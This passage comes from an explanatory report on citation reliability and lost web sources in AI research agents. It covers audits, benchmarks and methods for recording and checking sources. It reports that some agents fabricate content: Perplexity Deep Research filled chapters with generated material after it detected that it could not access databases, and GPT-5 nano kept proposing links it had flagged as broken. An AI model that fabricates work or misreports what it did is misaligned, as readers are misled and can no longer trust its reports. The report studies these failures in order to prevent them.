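Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although at least 92% of the links worked at every level. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For instance, more searching may lead a model to make more specific claims, or to combine several sources in one sentence and cite only one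 of them. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, whereas Claude's support fell gradually and levelled off after 50.

*DeepTRACE*, another audit, also found weak support for cited claims, with citation accuracy ranging from 40% to 80% across systems such as GPT-5, Perplexity and Gemini.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in biomedicine between links that work and links that support the claim. Jeong gave three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, unsolved research questions and access to ten biomedical databases. The models cited sources by identifier, mostly the numbers that PubMed, a database of medical literature, assigns to articles. Of 4,863 identifiers, only about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the program recorded an identifier as missing when a database refused a request for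 exceeding its rate limit.

Jeong then used a language model to check each claim against the title and abstract of the cited record. The model classified 15.9% of the 4,649 existing records as not supporting the claim at all. In one case, a tested model reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

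The rate depends on the judge. With a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, as judge, the rate was 10.6%, and people without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the model judges did. Reading only abstracts seems to have made little difference, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a rate of 16.1%. The rate varied widely among the three models, from 13% for DeepSeek-V4 to 57% for GLM-5.1, though the GLM-5.1 figure is based on only 97 citations.

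These models may invent identifiers more often than the low rate of non-existent ones suggests. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so an invented number of a plausible size usually opens a real but unrelated paper, whereas an invented web address usually fails. Some of the 15.9% may therefore be inventions that happened to match a record. The models had the opportunity to invent identifiers, since DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of one large set of questions without using any of its tools. GLM-5.1 had the highest share of non-existent identifiers, about 15%, and most of these were clinical trial registration numbers.

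## How lost sources affect a long task

Audits of research agents check the links in finished reports, but in a task that lasts several days, an agent may use a page many times before citing it. The agent finds the page in a search, reads it, takes notes, bases later steps on those notes and may return to the page to check them. The page can disappear or change at any of these points, and the agent often has no way of noticing.

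### One source from search to citation

Suppose an agent has three days to write a report on flood insurance in one state. On the first day, a search returns a page from the state's insurance regulator, and the snippet gives the number of policies. The page may have changed or disappeared since the search engine collected it. The agent can't tell, because the title, address and snippet look the same either way. If it takes the number from the snippet, it is using an old version of the page without knowing how old.

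The agent then requests the page. If the server returns an error code, the agent can detect the failure but often not its cause. It has to recognise a soft 404 or a blocking notice from the text. Missing parts of a page are harder to notice. If a script fails to load the table with the policy count, for example, the agent might conclude that the regulator doesn't publish the number. If the regulator revised the page before this first visit, the agent sees only the new version and has nothing to compare it with.

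Whether a page is blocked also depends on the agent's tools. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from DRBench, tested agents whose page reader tried a Firefox browser, then a direct request and finally a commercial scraping service. An agent limited to direct requests would fail to open more pages.

After reading a page, the agent writes a short note, such as "412,000 policies, state regulator". It may then drop the page's text, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. If the count excludes commercial buildings and the note leaves that out, the agent can recover that detail only by opening the page again.

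On the second day, the agent divides the number of policies by the number of homes to get a coverage rate, then uses it to estimate how much flood damage would be uninsured. Neither step requires the page, so if the regulator takes it down that morning, the agent won't notice, and its reasoning will be no worse as long as the note was right.

On the third day, the agent reopens the page to check its figures. If the page is dead, the agent gets an error and knows it can no longer check. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a site that accepted the first request may reject later ones as too frequent. If the page loads with a count of 398,000, the agent can't tell, unless it saved the original text, whether the regulator has updated the number or the note was wrong. Readers of Justice Breyer's dissent on public broadcasting had the same problem.

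Finally, the agent cites the page. If it skipped the check, it last saw the address working two days earlier, and a dead link will go unnoticed until a reader tries it.

### Losses over three days

Suppose the report relies on 100 sources, all of which worked when the agent first opened them. Under the constant-risk model behind the half-life formula, the chance that at least one of them dies within three days is

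P = 1 − 2^(−300/(365 × h))

where h is the half-life in years and 300 is the number of sources multiplied by the number of days. The table uses the one-year estimate for deep links from Garg and colleagues, which is probably too short, and the 6.2 years implied by the losses among Pew's pages from 2021.

| | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 6.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one source in 3 days | 43% | 9% |
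| Expected losses in 3 days | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Expected losses in the year after delivery | 50 | 11 |

Even with the shorter half-life, the expected loss during the task is less than one source. It would reach five sources if the task lasted 27 days, or about five and a half months with the longer half-life.

Far more pages are likely to fail at the first request. Rao and colleagues took addresses from search records and found that 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's either did not resolve or returned a 403 error. At those rates, an agent would have to request between 112 and 136 pages to read 100, and 12 to 36 of those requests would fail.

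Those numbers apply only if the agent's page reader does no better than the program that checked the links, and many page readers do better. Onweller and colleagues found far fewer failures, at most 6% for leading models. But they tested links in finished reports, so they didn't measure how often an agent failed to open a page and did without it.

Losing pages during the task is therefore usually a smaller problem than pages that were unavailable from the start, and much smaller than losses after delivery. Very recent posts are an exception. At the rates Pew measured for tweets, an agent working from 100 tweets posted that morning would probably lose 3 to 10 of them in three days.

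The table also covers only dead pages. Changes to a page's text are probably more common, but most studies of content drift compared copies made months or years apart, so they don't give a rate for three days.

The 43% and 9% figures were calculated as if each source were lost independently. But pages on the same domain share an owner, a registration and often a server, so they can all disappear at once. Garg and colleagues found that 36% of the domains in their sample no longer existed in June 2023. Those domains accounted for 22% of all the addresses, or about half of those they counted as dead at the time.

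Suppose the 100 sources are on 20 domains, with five on each, and a page disappears only when its whole domain does. With a half-life of one year, the chance of losing any source in three days falls from 43% to 11%, but each loss removes five sources. If half of the risk comes from domains and half from individual pages, the chance is about 29%. The expected number of lost sources is 0.57 in all three cases. Shared domains make losses less frequent but larger, which is worse for a chapter that takes all its figures from one agency's website. Blocking has a similar effect, because a site that blocks an agent from one page will often block it from the others.

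### How errors carry forward

*EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 384 runs in which one of three research agents (DeepDiver, WebSailor or WebExplorer) answered a factual question wrongly. In each run, the researchers looked for the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected. In 66% of runs, that mistake was misinterpreting the question or dividing it badly into smaller ones. In 24% it came during the search, and in 10% the agent had found the right facts but made a simple error at the end, such as adding them up incorrectly.

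Unreadable pages accounted for 43 of the runs, or 11%, almost half of the search failures. This category combines inaccessible addresses, blocks, pages that depend on scripts and faults in the browsing tool, so it doesn't show how much link rot contributed. The researchers also didn't rerun the tasks with the missing pages restored, and some of the 43 runs might have failed anyway.

An early mistake can shape an agent's later searches. One agent, asked how many children the actor Brendan Fraser has, focused on results about two of his sons and overlooked evidence of a third child, and its later searches reinforced the mistake. This agent had the evidence, but a failed fetch could have the same effect if the missing page were the only one that mentioned the third child.

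In the flood insurance example, the agent keeps using its note on the number of policies after the regulator's page has disappeared. The note does not indicate that the page is gone, so the agent may give it as much weight as a figure it can still check. If the agent had misread 142,000 as 412,000, the coverage rate and the damage estimate would both be wrong, but they would be consistent because both use that number. Comparing them would not reveal the mistake, and the agent could no longer check the number against the page.

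The risk grows with the number of figures a result needs. If each page has a 10% chance of being unreadable, and no other page has the same figure, an agent that needs five figures will get all of them only 59% of the time. Bosse and colleagues make a similar point about tasks where an agent must derive a number from several others. They write that the failure rate is raised to the power of the number of terms, but they must mean the success rate, since raising the failure rate to that power would make longer calculations safer.

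The source may also have been lost before the task began. A news article might quote the regulator's count and link to a page that no longer loads. The agent can cite the article, but it can't check whether the journalist copied the number correctly or left out a qualification. If four other articles repeat the number, the agent may believe it has five independent sources when all five articles rely on the same count.

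Two task types in *Deep Research Bench* test skills that help agents deal with lost sources. In one, the agent must judge how likely a claim is to be true, which includes working out whether sources that agree reached the same answer independently. In the other, it must trace a claim to its original source and return the URL and the relevant excerpt. One such claim is that more than 8 in 1,000 users clicked on a phishing link each month in 2024. If the original report had disappeared, an agent might mistake the oldest surviving article for the source.

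### References that change over a conversation

References can also change as the agent carries them from step to step, even if every page stays online. Ram (2025) tested this in *Citation Drift* with four of Meta's Llama models. Each model received 12 paragraphs based on a total of 36 well-known scientific papers. Over five turns, it had to summarise a paragraph and list the references, explain how they supported the claims, rewrite the text for a graduate student, simplify it for a 12-year-old, and add three related papers.

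Ram measured stability as the number of references shared by two consecutive answers divided by the number that appeared in either. The most stable model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.48, and two models scored zero. The share of references that were invented or incorrect ranged from 29% to 86%.

With three references per paragraph and three more at the end, a perfect model would have averaged about 0.88 rather than 1, because the last turn asks for new papers. That is still far above 0.48, but other features of the study make its exact figures doubtful. The paper states that the drift rate equals one minus the stability score, yet the two published figures don't add up to one for any model. It also lists live checking of DOIs as future work, so a real paper that a model added in the last turn may have counted as invented.

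The sample is also small, since what the paper calls 240 conversations are 240 answers from 48 conversations. Ram describes no web access, so the models had only the conversation and their training. An agent that copies addresses from its search results, as newer versions of ChatGPT mostly do, is in a better position. The study is more relevant to agents that repeatedly rewrite their own notes, with the references embedded in the text.

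*Drift No More?* (2025) reports more favourable results for long conversations in general. In rewriting tasks and simulated dialogues, the models' answers drifted from the original goal only up to a point and then stabilised, and reminders of the goal reduced the drift. The study did not track individual references, where small errors matter more. A summary can still be useful after losing some detail, but one wrong character in a web address can break the link.

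### What agents do when a fetch fails

An agent that can't open a page can look for the information elsewhere, admit the gap or make something up. Looking elsewhere is often the best choice if the agent cites what it actually read. An agent looking for the number of flood insurance policies could use the regulator's annual report, but it shouldn't rely on an insurer's advertisement.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that agents make things up. The team, at the phone maker OPPO, made DRBench's 100 questions into more detailed assignments to create a test called FINDER. From about 1,000 reports written by agents, it developed DEFT, a classification of failures into 14 types. The most common type, with 19% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning plausible methods, data or references with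 no basis. The next most common, with 16%, was failing to gather enough outside information, and the two tended to occur together.

In one case, Perplexity Deep Research had to review twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using data from bibliographic databases. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent detected that it could not access the databases but kept to its original plan of 11 chapters and filled them with content it had generated. A clearer error message would not have helped, because the agent had already detected the problem.

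This single case involved databases rather than a dead page. The 19% is also weaker evidence about failed fetches than it may seem. It is a share of the recorded failures, not of the reports. The category for too little outside information mainly describes agents that relied on what they already knew, so its link with fabrication may come from agents that barely searched. Bosse and colleagues saw similar behavior in commercial research tools, some of which made up an answer without any research when the prompt also contained formatting instructions.

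FINDER's assignments may also encourage fabrication. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which the agents presumably couldn't conduct. To report honestly, an agent would have had to leave the interviews out and fail to meet the instructions. People do ask for things that an agent can't deliver, but such requests are probably less common in ordinary use than in this test.

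Agents can also waste effort on a page they can't open. *Deep Research Bench* lists errors by one agent that planned to visit OpenAI's website again after an earlier attempt failed because the site blocks bots, and by another that searched for an article although it had already seen the link. The paper also lists blocked pages and 404 errors, but it focuses on errors that a model could label reliably, such as repeated searches and forgotten information. It does not measure how often agents responded well to a failed fetch.

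Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for checking links, a more direct test of whether a model acts on a warning. GPT-5 nano, a small model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged. In its answers, 48 apparently invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were not live, compared with 0.6% for the larger GPT-5.1. These models were replacing links in an answer, which is easier than revising conclusions that depend on a missing page.

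None of these studies compares the same agent on the same task with and without a working source. They show that agents sometimes fabricate content or ignore a failure, but not how often agents find a good substitute or say that information is missing.

### Testing agents on a changing web

Lost and altered pages also make agents hard to test. A question an agent could answer in March may be impossible in June because the key page has gone, or much easier because someone has posted the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, had leaked onto the website Hugging Face alone. Search engines change too, and *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes results hard to reproduce.

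Agents vary from run to run as well. Li and colleagues report that WebSailor answered 18% of one set of questions correctly in a single run, but only 6% correctly in each of three runs. On the live web, it is hard to tell how much of such variation comes from the agent and how much from its sources.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported every part of it. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for replacements where it was inadequate. The team also added pages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. The final collection has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

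The collection lets researchers change one part of a system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older search method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer method based on a language model. An unannounced change to a commercial search engine could therefore be mistaken for a large change in the agent.

The results also show how much an agent depends on finding its sources. GPT-4.1 answered 4% of the questions with no documents, 35% with the better search method, and 93% when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents. These scores suggest that a capable model can do little on such questions without the evidence, though they don't measure the effect of a single dead page.

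Every document in the collection is readable, so agents never encounter a dead link or a refusal. The selection of questions also favours accessible pages. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 (12%) of the 1,142 questions for which o3 had proposed sources, because they failed to collect at least one of the pages. Some addresses were invented, and other pages were difficult to scrape. The latter are the most likely to cause trouble for an agent on the live web. The collection also lacks interactive pages and PDFs whose text a program can't extract.

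Researchers have since moved to larger collections. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and on a version with 553 million web documents. The larger collection makes searching more realistic, but it includes only questions for which the documents support every step of the answer, so nothing essential is missing.

Bosse and colleagues, at the research company FutureSearch, built a frozen copy of part of the web for *Deep Research Bench*. Their system, RetroSearch, sends each query to a live Google search service, removes any result without a saved copy, and writes new snippets for the rest. The agent's search is therefore close to a normal one, except that almost every page it finds will open.

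RetroSearch still depends on live search results, so it is not completely frozen. If a page disappears and Google stops listing it, an agent will no longer find it by searching, even though the store has a copy. The researchers collected all their results within two months to limit this problem, but it would grow if they reused the same store for years.

Agents scored about as well on RetroSearch, the frozen copy, as on the live web. RetroSearch removes most failed fetches, so agents should have done noticeably better with it if those failures had been a major problem in these 89 tasks. However, the agents on the live web had three ways to open a page and were limited to 50 actions per task. The result may not apply to agents with simpler tools or to tasks that last for days.

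Frozen collections are also useful for testing forecasting agents on past events, because they can exclude later reports of the outcomes. FutureSearch tests agents on 2,386 questions about events whose outcomes are already known. FutureSearch's latest results are from June to August 2026.

Li and colleagues tested for weaknesses by rewording questions and search queries, and they note that inaccessible pages need a different kind of test. A fixed collection of documents would be a good basis for such a test. Researchers could run an agent twice on the same question, once with a key document available and once with a 404 or 403 error in its place, and compare the answers and citations. They could also change a figure in the document between the agent's first and second visits and see whether the agent notices.

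## Checking, saving and recording sources in an agent

An agent can protect its citations while it reads, just before it delivers the report, and after delivery. The later checks depend on what the agent saved earlier.

### Citing only pages the agent has opened

The simplest way to prevent invented addresses is to not let the model write addresses. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, assigns an identifier to each page the agent opens successfully, and the agent cites that identifier. The agent is not allowed to cite search results or failed visits. The software can then fill in the address from its own log, so the model cannot misspell it.

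*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a looser rule. Its agent may open only addresses that a search returned, but it can cite a search snippet without opening the page. The limit on addresses prevents invented ones, but the agent can still base claims on outdated snippets. Both rules are instructions in a prompt, so a program still has to reject citations that break them.

*ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that takes every paper it cites from a scholarly database, reads the full text and records where it came from. In the project's audit, systems that didn't do this invented up to 21% of their references.

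A page can open without showing its content. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages with a program that does not run scripts. Of the pages that returned a 200 (success) code, 20.9% lacked the main content and instead had something like an empty page frame, a robot test, a block notice or an error message. A language model classified the pages and was probably too strict. When a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate for that part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. A similar correction would lower the overall figure to about 16%.

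Simple tests catch most of these cases. Zhang flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if a link to an inner page had redirected to the home page, or if the response resembled the site's response to a random, non-existent address. For ordinary pages, these tests caught 79% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones.

An agent can then reopen only the flagged pages in a real browser, since browsers are much slower. In a simulation, this produced about as much usable content as opening every page in a browser, but took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6, or about 10 minutes instead of 34 for 100 sources opened one after another. The share of unusable pages that the agent would have accepted fell from 26% to 8%.

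### The source record

A source record is the information an agent keeps about a page it used. The table shows an invented record for the state insurance regulator's page in the flood insurance example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Address | insurance.example/flood/policy-count |
| Retrieved | December 1, 2026, 09:14:32 UTC, directly from the site |
| Status and outcome | 200; main content present |
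| Snapshot | Wayback Machine, December 1, 2026, 09:16:05 UTC |
| Saved text | Full text, 6,480 characters, in a private file |
| Hash of the saved text | 7c1e…b90d (shortened) |
| Passage | "As of September 30, 412,000 residential flood policies were in force. This count excludes commercial buildings." |
| Origin of the figure | The regulator's own count |
| Used for | Number of policies, coverage rate, damage estimate |

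The passage includes the sentence about commercial buildings, which a short note might leave out.

The recorded retrieval time has to be the time when someone fetched the page, which may be earlier than the agent's request. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unguessable codes on web pages they controlled, asked AI search tools about them and watched their server logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI often answered from stored copies, including copies they had fetched for other customers. OpenAI's tool began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old version for a day or more.

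The origin of the figure matters because agents often credit a source they know only through another page. A small pilot in *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) examined 33 citations in an agent's output, and a reviewer judged that 20 of them came through an intermediary. The reviewer checked the credited source for 15 of those 20 and found that it fully supported the claim in only two cases. The project now records who supplied each claim, which source the agent credited and how many steps lie between them.

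The agent should record which claim each passage supports as it works, because this is hard to reconstruct later. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tried to trace material from 54 research runs into the first drafts by looking for the same address or at least 20 identical characters. The median share of draft material that matched was only 2%, and the project abandoned the method as insufficient.

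In systems with several agents, the agents also have to pass their records on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a system that gives the writing agent a numbered list of every address the other agents have verified. Such a list helps prevent invented links, but the writing agent also needs the source passages so that it doesn't attach a fact to the wrong page.

### What a hash proves

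A hash, or fingerprint, shows that a text has changed but not how. The new hash would look unrelated to the old one whether the regulator changed 412,000 to 398,000 or rewrote the whole page, so the agent also needs the saved text to see what is different.

If the saved text still produces the recorded hash, nobody has changed the text since the agent computed the hash. This assumes that nobody has replaced the hash as well, so another person or organisation should hold a copy of it. Printing the hash in the report is one way to give others a copy.

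A matching hash does not prove that the page ever contained the text, because an agent can hash text it made up. It also does not prove that the text is true or supports the claim. A snapshot from an independent archive is better evidence of what was on the page.

*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, hashes only the part of a file that a fact depends on, so unrelated edits do not cause false alarms. If that part changes, the system marks the fact as stale and does not answer questions that rely on it until the fact has been rebuilt.

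This works less well for web pages, where a correction may appear above an unchanged passage. An agent that has kept the exact words can also search for them, so a hash of the passage adds little. A hash of the page's full text is more useful because the agent can use it to decide quickly whether a closer comparison is necessary.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

An agent can attach citations as it writes or add them to a finished draft. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents retrieve them before writing, while 18% look for sources afterwards. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing during writing needs only one pass but can depend on how well the model follows formatting instructions. Tracing sources afterwards takes more computation.

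Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations after an answer is written with adding them during writing. They used four datasets and mostly a small Llama model. Human raters found adequate support for every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. They found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively. These last two figures may include answers that cited real sources missing from the test's reference collection.

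Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most. The evidence for the second recommendation is hard to interpret. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness. Correctness combines precision with recall, the share of the right sources that the model cited, so a score of 94% requires recall of at least 89%. Coverage was only 27%, even though the paper defines it in almost the same way as recall.

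Giving the model retrieved documents made a larger difference than the timing of its citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited sources while writing.

Another drawback of adding citations after writing is that the cited page may agree with the sentence but not be where the research agent got the information. Rao and colleagues mention a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind. It is safer to attach source records during writing and use the second pass to check them. If that pass finds a better source, the agent can add it with its own retrieval date.

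### Testing links before delivery

Rao and colleagues released a small program, urlhealth, that an agent can use to check its links. It works as follows:

1. Request the page's headers, or the whole page if necessary.
2. If the server returns a 200, label the link LIVE.
3. If it returns a 404, look for a snapshot in the Wayback Machine. Label the link DEAD if there is one and LIKELY_HALLUCINATED if there is none.
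4. Label the link UNKNOWN if there is any other status code or the connection fails.

DEAD corresponds to what this reference calls a stale URL. The program is conservative about declaring links broken, so it labels some lost pages UNKNOWN, including pages on lapsed domains and pages that return a 410. It labels soft 404s LIVE.

The team tested urlhealth on 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search the web and check links in the same turn, while Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its links in a separate turn after writing.

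| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without the tool | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving links in final answers with the tool | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Average rounds of checking | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Proposed links: LIVE | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Proposed links: DEAD | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Proposed links: LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
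| Proposed links: UNKNOWN | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

The last four rows are shares of all the links a model proposed with the tool, while the final-answer row covers only the links in its final answers. For GPT-5.1, 2.4% of the proposed links were dead or probably invented, compared with 0.6% in the final answers. For Claude, the share rose from 0.5% to 0.8%. This could happen if Claude removed more good links than bad ones, but we can't tell how many links each model repaired because the denominators differ.

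The final rates also leave out dead links among the UNKNOWN ones. Of the 600 unclear ExpertQA links that Rao and colleagues opened in a browser, 11% were dead. If the final answers had the same proportion of UNKNOWN links as the proposed ones, and 11% of those links were also dead, the true failure rates would be about 1.5% for Gemini, 2.5% for Claude and 2.8% for GPT-5.1. The rates without the tool would also be higher. The improvement is therefore real, especially for GPT-5.1, but the claim that fewer than 1% of links still fail is probably too optimistic.

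In other settings, an unknown source is more likely to be fake. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a manual check of 35 references that an automated search could not settle. Sixteen were fabricated, four existed and 15 remained uncertain. A report should therefore label unknown links as unchecked. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of search agents, has a separate category for citations that fail only because of access problems, such as timeouts and blocks, which excludes fabricated addresses and pages that do not support the claim.

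A model can ignore the warnings, as GPT-5 nano did, so the software around it should hold back any report that still contains flagged links.

### Checking the passages

An agent can pass the urlhealth check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and Onweller and colleagues found that pages with working links often don't support the claims that cite them. The agent therefore also has to look for each recorded passage on the current page.

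Zhang shows why this check has to exclude unusable responses. The study took 6,156 pairs of claims and sources from ExpertQA, each with a source passage saved in 2023, and fetched the pages again in October 2026. A language model then judged whether each page still supported its claim. When the study treated every 200 response as the real page, 21.9% of the sources that had once supported a claim no longer seemed to. Without the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%.

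Some of the excluded cases were real losses. Of the 274 apparent changes, 96 were error pages, substitute pages or parked domains, which would not help a human reader either. Another 121 were blocks, robot tests or incomplete pages, where a person using an ordinary browser might have seen the original content. Only the remaining 57 were usable pages that no longer supported the claims citing them.

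The 5.8% figure is far below the 76% of cited pages whose text Jones and colleagues found had changed. The studies used different sources and time spans, but the gap suggests that most edits to a page leave the cited claim intact.

### Rechecking and repairing after delivery

Most losses occur after delivery, so a report that people will keep using needs regular checks. With monthly checks, a dead link goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. At the half-lives used in the three-day example, a report with 100 sources would have roughly one to four new dead links a month.

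If a link fails, repeating the check through the same AI tool may not help. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's tool kept reporting an error for up to about 11 hours after they had repaired the page, and did not request the page again in that time. A checker should contact the site directly, on several days.

If the page really is gone, the next step is to find the replacement closest to what the agent read.

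| Order | Fallback | What to verify | What to tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snapshot from near the retrieval date | It contains the recorded passage | The original is unavailable; give the snapshot's date |
| 2 | The same page at a new address | The passage is still there and nobody has corrected it | The new address, the date of the check and any changes |
| 3 | Copy found through a DOI or other persistent identifier | It is the version the agent used | The identifier and the version |
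| 4 | Another source | It is independent and supports the claim | It replaces the original source; give any difference in the figures |
| 5 | Withdraw the claim | Which other results depend on it | A dated correction that lists those results |

For a journal article, the DOI is usually worth trying first. Other pages may not be in the archive, since only about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample had a snapshot. An agent can make a snapshot more likely by submitting each cited page to the Internet Archive's Save Page Now service when it reads the page. If the agent's private copy is the only one left, the agent can keep the claim in its report but should tell readers that they cannot see the source.

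Withdrawing a claim can also invalidate others that depend on it. If the regulator's count turns out to be wrong, the coverage rate and the damage estimate must be withdrawn too, and the "used for" field shows where to find them. *EA-Graph* handles such dependencies by grading each fact as proven, partial or unknown and giving a derived result the lowest grade among the facts behind it. A coverage rate based on a proven number of policies and a partly supported number of homes would be graded partial.

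### What commercial agents store and show

Anthropic's web fetch tool gives developers much of what a source record needs. According to *Web fetch tool*, it returns a page's address, full text and retrieval time, plus the cited passage and its position in the text if the developer turns on citations. The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, mainly to stop attackers from tricking the model into sending out private data inside an address. The model can still write an invented link in its answer.

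Failures are harder to record. Anthropic's interface uses one error code for every HTTP error, so a developer can't tell a missing page from a refused one. It also returns a 200 status when a fetch fails and puts the error in the body of the response, so a log of status codes alone would show a success.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns page content in encrypted form, which developers can pass back to the model but can't read. Each citation includes up to 150 characters of the source, so a developer who wants a full record has to fetch the page as well.

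Chen and colleagues tested tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google between September and November 2026. Only Anthropic's developer interface reported when it had retrieved a page. In tests on popular home pages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. None of the services showed ordinary users how old a copy was.

Users also can't easily tell how much of a page the system read. Tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all missed text that loads through scripts, and xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page, without any notice. These results come from short questions, so the companies' research agents may behave differently. Practices also change quickly. Anthropic began to respect one type of storage restriction during the study.

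### Costs and permissions

Storing pages costs little. The median home page in the tests by Chen and colleagues was 158 kilobytes, so 100 pages of that size take up about 16 megabytes. Having a model reread pages costs more, because companies bill for each token, the unit of text that models process. Anthropic estimates that a 10-kilobyte page contains about 2,500 tokens, so rereading 100 such pages would take about 250,000 tokens per check. That is a good reason to search for the exact passage first and call on a model only when the passage is missing.

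Fetching sources also puts load on websites. xAI's tool typically sent six requests per question, and none of the three companies' tools waited when a server sent an instruction to retry later. Scheduled checks would add to this load. Zhang limited the load by waiting at least a second between requests to the same site.

An agent may also lack permission to fetch a page. Chen and colleagues quote OpenAI's position that robots.txt rules may not apply to its fetches because a person starts them. That argument is weaker for a monthly check that runs automatically. If a site refuses automated visits, a person can open the page, or the report can mark the link as unchecked.

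Web archives have limited resources, and agents could send them many requests. An agent can reduce the load by saving only the pages it cites and reusing a snapshot from the same day if one exists. Some publishers block archives, so the agent's own copy may be the only record of what it read.

Publishing that copy could infringe copyright. *VeriTrace* (2026), a research agent project, uses only short excerpts with links, follows robots.txt and avoids pages behind paywalls or logins. Zhang keeps the full pages privately for audits and plans to release only the addresses, labels and derived data.

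Private copies help the agent's operator more than its readers. An operator can use one to settle whether the agent misread a page, but a reader has to trust that the copy is genuine. If the operator published a hash of the copy, a reader who later received the copy could check it against the hash, but couldn't read it until then. Operators can offer more by publishing the exact passage with a few surrounding sentences and letting an independent auditor inspect the full text on request.
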